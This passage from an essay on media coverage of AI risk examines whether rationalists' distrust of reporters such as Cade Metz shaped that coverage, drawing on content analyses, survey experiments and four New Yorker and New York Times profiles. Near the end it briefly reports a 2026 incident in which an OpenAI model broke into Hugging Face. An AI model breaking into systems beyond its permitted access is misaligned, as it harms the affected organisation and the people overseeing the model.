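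Outlets far from Berkeley apparently didn't give existential risk much more coverage, although we would expect them to if the quarrel had suppressed the subject. Existential risk appeared in only 9 percent of articles about harms in Europe and the Middle East, the region with the highest share. Swedish writers had little reason to care how the Times treated a Californian blogger, yet *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) classed only 9 of 74 Swedish articles as mainly about risk, compared with 16 about ethics and 10 about regulation.

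Political differences between outlets give the theory slightly more support. Right-leaning outlets in the 27-country sample mentioned existential risk in 9.1 percent of their articles about harms, and left-leaning outlets in 6.8 percent. Rationalists' worst quarrels have been with left-leaning newspapers, so they might expect a gap in this direction. But it could easily have another cause. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, found that when American outlets wrote about unsafe AI, those on the right stressed catastrophe and loss of control, while those on the left stressed unreliable chatbots with weak safeguards. The two sides also disagreed about which groups AI treats unfairly. Partisan habits like these would produce a small gap even if rationalists had cooperated fully with the press.

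### Whom reporters quote

Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, counted the people quoted or mentioned in a sample of New York Times articles about AI from January to March 2024. Sixty-seven percent of those quoted worked in the commercial technology industry, and only 3.5 percent of those mentioned came from civil society organisations. Barakat also noticed that company insiders usually appeared as experts on what the technology could do, while academics and nonprofit leaders appeared as sceptics.

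A 2018 study of British news, cited by Nieman Lab, found that industry supplied 33 percent of the sources in AI coverage, almost twice as many as universities. Among the 208 American articles in Vicsek's study, 155 cited somebody from a company and eight cited an activist. Safety researchers refusing to talk to reporters would produce numbers like these, but so would several other things. Activists of every kind are rarely cited, including those who worry about surveillance or biased algorithms and have no tradition of avoiding reporters.

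Barakat's categories also can't isolate the people who matter here. A nonprofit researcher who fears human extinction from AI is in the same category as one who studies online hate speech. A safety researcher at Anthropic counts as part of the technology industry, even if warning readers about it.

Refusals might matter more than the totals indicate if they involve a reporter who writes much of the coverage. *The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) examined 3,098 articles that The New York Times, The Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo published between January 2010 and May 2021. The articles had 1,098 authors, but a handful of them wrote a large share. Metz alone wrote close to 200 for Wired and the Times, about one in six of the articles from those two outlets. A researcher who refuses to talk to Metz therefore gives up a much larger share of the coverage than one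 who refuses an average reporter.

Some evidence also links an article's tone to its choice of sources. Vicsek and colleagues found that 71 percent of articles citing only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion mainly stressed its benefits, compared with 12 percent of articles citing nobody with such a stake. This doesn't prove that the sources set the tone, since a reporter who has decided to write about a promising product is likely to call the company that makes it. But it makes the first row of the table plausible. If independent researchers don't answer reporters, company executives may become the main people explaining the danger, and readers may then suspect that the warning is advertising.

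### What reporters say about access

Nobody seems to have surveyed AI reporters about access either, so the only evidence is statements by individuals. Metz has complained of almost daily refusals. In the comments on *Why Talk to Journalists*, its author, utilistrutil, told a critical reader that journalists are "very cynical in general" and that rationalists are "very suspicious of journalists".

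Reporters have also lost access to technology companies, for reasons unrelated to LessWrong. Steven Levy, who has covered technology for more than four decades, told Columbia Journalism Review that he arranged his first visit to Microsoft's office, in 1984, with a phone call, and talked to Steve Ballmer and then Bill Gates with no press officer in the room. Rationalists' refusals to talk to the press may therefore have mattered less than it seems, because reporters already expected refusals, or more, because reporters who can't reach engineers at the companies need outside experts.

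Reporters who cover AI develop their own ethics as they go, and they differ over how to frame the subject and whom to use as sources, according to The Objective's *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?* (2026). Two reporters with equal access to the same researcher could therefore write very different articles.

### Errors

No content analysis has compared the accuracy of articles whose sources cooperated with articles whose sources refused. The best example of the theory that refusal makes articles less accurate is The Guardian's 2024 article about Lighthaven. Its reporters did not attend the event they described, and they made mistakes that a visit might have prevented. The best counterexample is the 2021 Times article. Metz had hours of help from Scott Aaronson and others, and the passage that caused the most anger consisted of two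 true sentences.

The Times articles in Barakat's study used the word "chatbot" 180 times, but used "large language models" and "natural language processing", the names of the technology behind chatbots, fewer than 20 times. The newspaper had excellent access to the companies that build these systems, which hints that a lack of access did not cause the vague language. An editor who thinks readers dislike jargon will cut it even if engineers have explained it to the reporter.

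Errors in coverage of AI risk are hard to count because experts disagree about which claims are wrong. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports what AI experts named as the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One said that people "rule out [catastrophic risk] as impossible". Another answered, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" An article that satisfied one of these experts would probably seem misleading to the other. A fair count could include only mistakes that both would recognise, such as wrong names, dates and figures, but rationalists' main complaints have not been about those.

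### What the stories do to readers

Any change in coverage caused by distrust matters only if coverage affects what people think. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best evidence on this, from three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 3,000 people split evenly between Britain and the United States in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

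The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, a second read five about its present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated AI's capabilities. In May and June they also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much each would matter.

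The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The experiments gave little support to critics' fear that such stories distract people from harms that are already happening. In May, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. In June, with more participants, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. All the groups in June also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

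A quarter of a point is a modest effect, and it came from five headlines that people read just before answering. Regular readers see many more stories but forget most of them. The experiments also do not cover effects on governments or funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, points out that talk of existential risk could still draw money, expertise and regulators' attention away from present harms, even if individual readers remain as worried about those harms as before.

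Hoes and Gilardi varied the danger but not the people warning of it, which is the main limit on applying their study to the quarrel between rationalists and reporters. None of their groups read that the warning was "near-religious", or that it came from people who live together in group houses. Researchers could fairly easily test whether such descriptions matter by giving everyone the same argument, attributed either to a famous scientist or to a community with its own solstice ceremony, and asking how convincing it was. Until then, the belief that personality stories make readers dismiss the argument remains a reasonable guess.

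### Four articles about one community

The New Yorker and The New York Times have each published two long articles about rationalists or people close to them, which allows a rough comparison:

| Article | Access and trust | Voices | Case for AI risk | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The New Yorker, 2020 (Lewis-Kraus) | Appeared at the height of the dispute over Alexander's name and left out his surname | Alexander, in his own words | Not its main subject | Aaronson praised it, Hacker News users disagreed about it, and Metz thought it unfair to him |
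| The New York Times, 2021 (Metz) | Long interviews with Aaronson and others, but Alexander withdrew before discussing his blog | Sam Altman, David Friedman and Kelsey Piper, among others | Mentioned the belief to explain the confidence of DeepMind's founders, without giving the reasons for it | Rationalists and several outsiders called it misleading, while Spiers largely defended it |
| The New Yorker, 2024 (Marantz) | Time with Grace in Berkeley, and visits to gatherings | Worried researchers and the accelerationists who oppose them | Presented through the people who disagree about it | Grace found it accurate, while others wanted fewer personal anecdotes |
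| The New York Times, 2025 (Metz) | Some members talked to Metz, while others avoided him | Outside scholars, as well as the community | Summarised the belief and called the concern "near-religious" | Readers on LessWrong objected to the religious language |

One reader of ZMD's interview with Metz complained that, for comment on Lighthaven, Metz had chosen an archaeologist and a nun who teaches theology. They are sensible people to ask whether a movement resembles a religion, but poor judges of whether AI is dangerous. The choice followed from the religious framing, and more cooperation from rationalists would not necessarily have changed it.

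The rationalist community liked the New Yorker's articles better than the Times's, but the articles differ in too many other ways to conclude that trust produced the better ones. Metz wrote both of the Times articles, while the New Yorker's came from two writers at a magazine that gives its subjects far more space. The articles of 2020 and 2021 appeared before most readers had heard of a chatbot that could write an essay, so their writers had less reason to explain the danger. Rationalists also liked the 2021 article least, even though they gave its writer more help than most reporters get.

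With so few cases, the pattern could also be luck. If exactly two of the four articles were bound to please the community, for reasons unconnected with the outlet, both would be The New Yorker's one time in six by chance, because there are six ways to choose two articles from four. The sample is also not random, because people remember these four articles for the arguments they caused. A 900-word news story that explained the danger fairly and offended nobody would never have made the list. The last column mostly records whether the community liked an article, not whether it was accurate.

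A convincing study would need hundreds of articles, a record of which sources each reporter contacted and which refused to talk, and judges who didn't know which outlet or writer they were reading. The record of refusals would be the hardest to obtain, because newsrooms don't publish one and articles usually don't mention sources who ignored an email.

### Metz and Roose

Metz and Kevin Roose are a better comparison in one respect, because they have worked for the same newspaper under the same standards. Rationalists treated them differently. The signatories of the "right to warn" letter chose Roose to cover it, and he also wrote the profile of Yudkowsky that Metz had been preparing.

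Zack Davis (ZMD) suspected that Yudkowsky refused to talk to Metz. If he did, the distrust determined who wrote the Times profile of Yudkowsky, which is one of its clearest effects on any published article. But the Times still published a profile, and its "prophet of doom" headline, probably written by an editor, was as religious as Metz's "temple", so the comparison to religion evidently appealed to others at the newspaper besides Metz, the one reporter whom rationalists avoided.

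The distrust also did not stop Metz from covering AI risk, since he did not need LessWrong's help to interview Geoffrey Hinton in 2023. From what he told Davis, his scepticism seems to come at least partly from talking to AI researchers who reject the warning about AI. Those researchers would still have rejected it if he had been on better terms with the rationalists in Berkeley.

The two men also had different jobs. As a columnist, Roose could give his opinions, while Metz was a news reporter and was supposed to do so sparingly. Sources choose reporters they expect to treat them well, so if Roose's articles are friendlier, that may be why he had access rather than a result of it. Vicsek and colleagues took one of their examples of enthusiastic language from a 2021 article by Roose, which contains the prediction that AI will "transform all realms of human experience". Those may be the words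 of someone in the article rather than Roose's own, and that year he called AI systems "clunky and erratic at times". Still, he was writing about very large claims for AI three years before the letter's signatories came to him.

Scepticism about AI risk was common outside the Times. *Big bang, low bar*, an academic article about how people assess unlikely disasters, discusses a 2023 editorial in the scientific journal Nature that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Nature's editors took this dismissive view even though they had no history with Alexander or Yudkowsky. A week after the editorial, The Washington Post quoted critics who said warnings about AI risk "sound closer to a religion than research".

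### Other explanations

The New York Observer and The Verge were already using the personality frame in 2012, before most of the refusals, and the partygoers the Observer described had talked freely. Reporters like stories about unusual people, and a group that expects the end of the world and holds its own ceremonies would have attracted them in any case. The articles must also have caused some of the distrust.

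Newsrooms also generally prefer bad news, which Piper and Pearman (2026) tried to measure in *The Many Morals of AI*. (This is Andrew Piper of McGill University, not Kelsey Piper of Vox.) They used two language models to identify the moral of each article in a collection from 12 outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. Cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North American articles about AI than in those from the other regions. But the models also rated 40.8 percent of North American articles on other subjects as negative, compared with 33.1 percent of those about AI. After the researchers adjusted for how negative each article was, the gap in cautionary morals fell to 5 points.

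This adjustment may remove too much, because warning of a danger usually makes an article negative. The simpler comparison is more persuasive. North American outlets were more negative about other news than about AI, so they hardly seem to have singled AI out. Financial pressure adds to the preference. *The Case for Journalism on AI* says that outlets which depend on clicks have little incentive to pay for in-depth reporting. The same pressure favours frightening headlines and stories about colourful group houses over careful accounts of how training can go wrong, even when sources cooperate fully.

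Some critics think the press has given warnings about AI too much space, which is the opposite of the rationalists' complaint. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argues that dystopian stories have far outweighed utopian ones, and quotes an expert who calls the result the "Hollywood-ification" of what the public knows about AI. Both complaints could be right, since newspapers can mention doom often and still explain it badly.

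Company publicity explains much of when the press covers AI and which sources it uses. The British study from 2018 found that nearly 60 percent of articles about AI followed the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. The later release of ChatGPT was the largest such event. But companies do not control the tone of coverage. *Less hype, more drama*, from the University of Manchester, describes research on three leading newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. Their coverage was more critical than complaints about AI hype would suggest.

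The effect of famous scientists' warnings on coverage is harder to separate from the effect of ChatGPT's launch. Ryazanov's collection ends on 31 May 2023, so it includes the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the one-sentence statement on extinction. After the launch, words for warning became up to three times as common in sentences about AI, and references to leaders and quoted statements also increased. Reporters who could quote famous scientists lost less when a rationalist refused to talk to them, but they also had less reason to win rationalists' trust.

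It is too early to say how far the community's own outlets and the reporters it funded made up for any loss. The largest of these content analyses stop in 2024, when the Tarbell Center had only seven fellows. That was too few to have much effect on coverage, since Ryazanov and colleagues found hundreds of articles a month on just 18 sites. Piper's reporting on OpenAI's exit agreements shows that one well-connected journalist can make a large difference to a particular story, though that story was about contracts rather than extinction.

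For the same reason, the large studies do not cover the AI incidents of 2026. Columbia Journalism Review describes one of these, a break-in at Hugging Face by an OpenAI model, as the first wake-up call for many Americans. In September, 86 percent of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll wanted AI companies to follow independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. People can want such standards because of hacking or fraud, so the poll does not show how many expect a catastrophe. But a large majority had come to want these standards after years of articles that treated fear of AI as the belief of an odd group of Californians.
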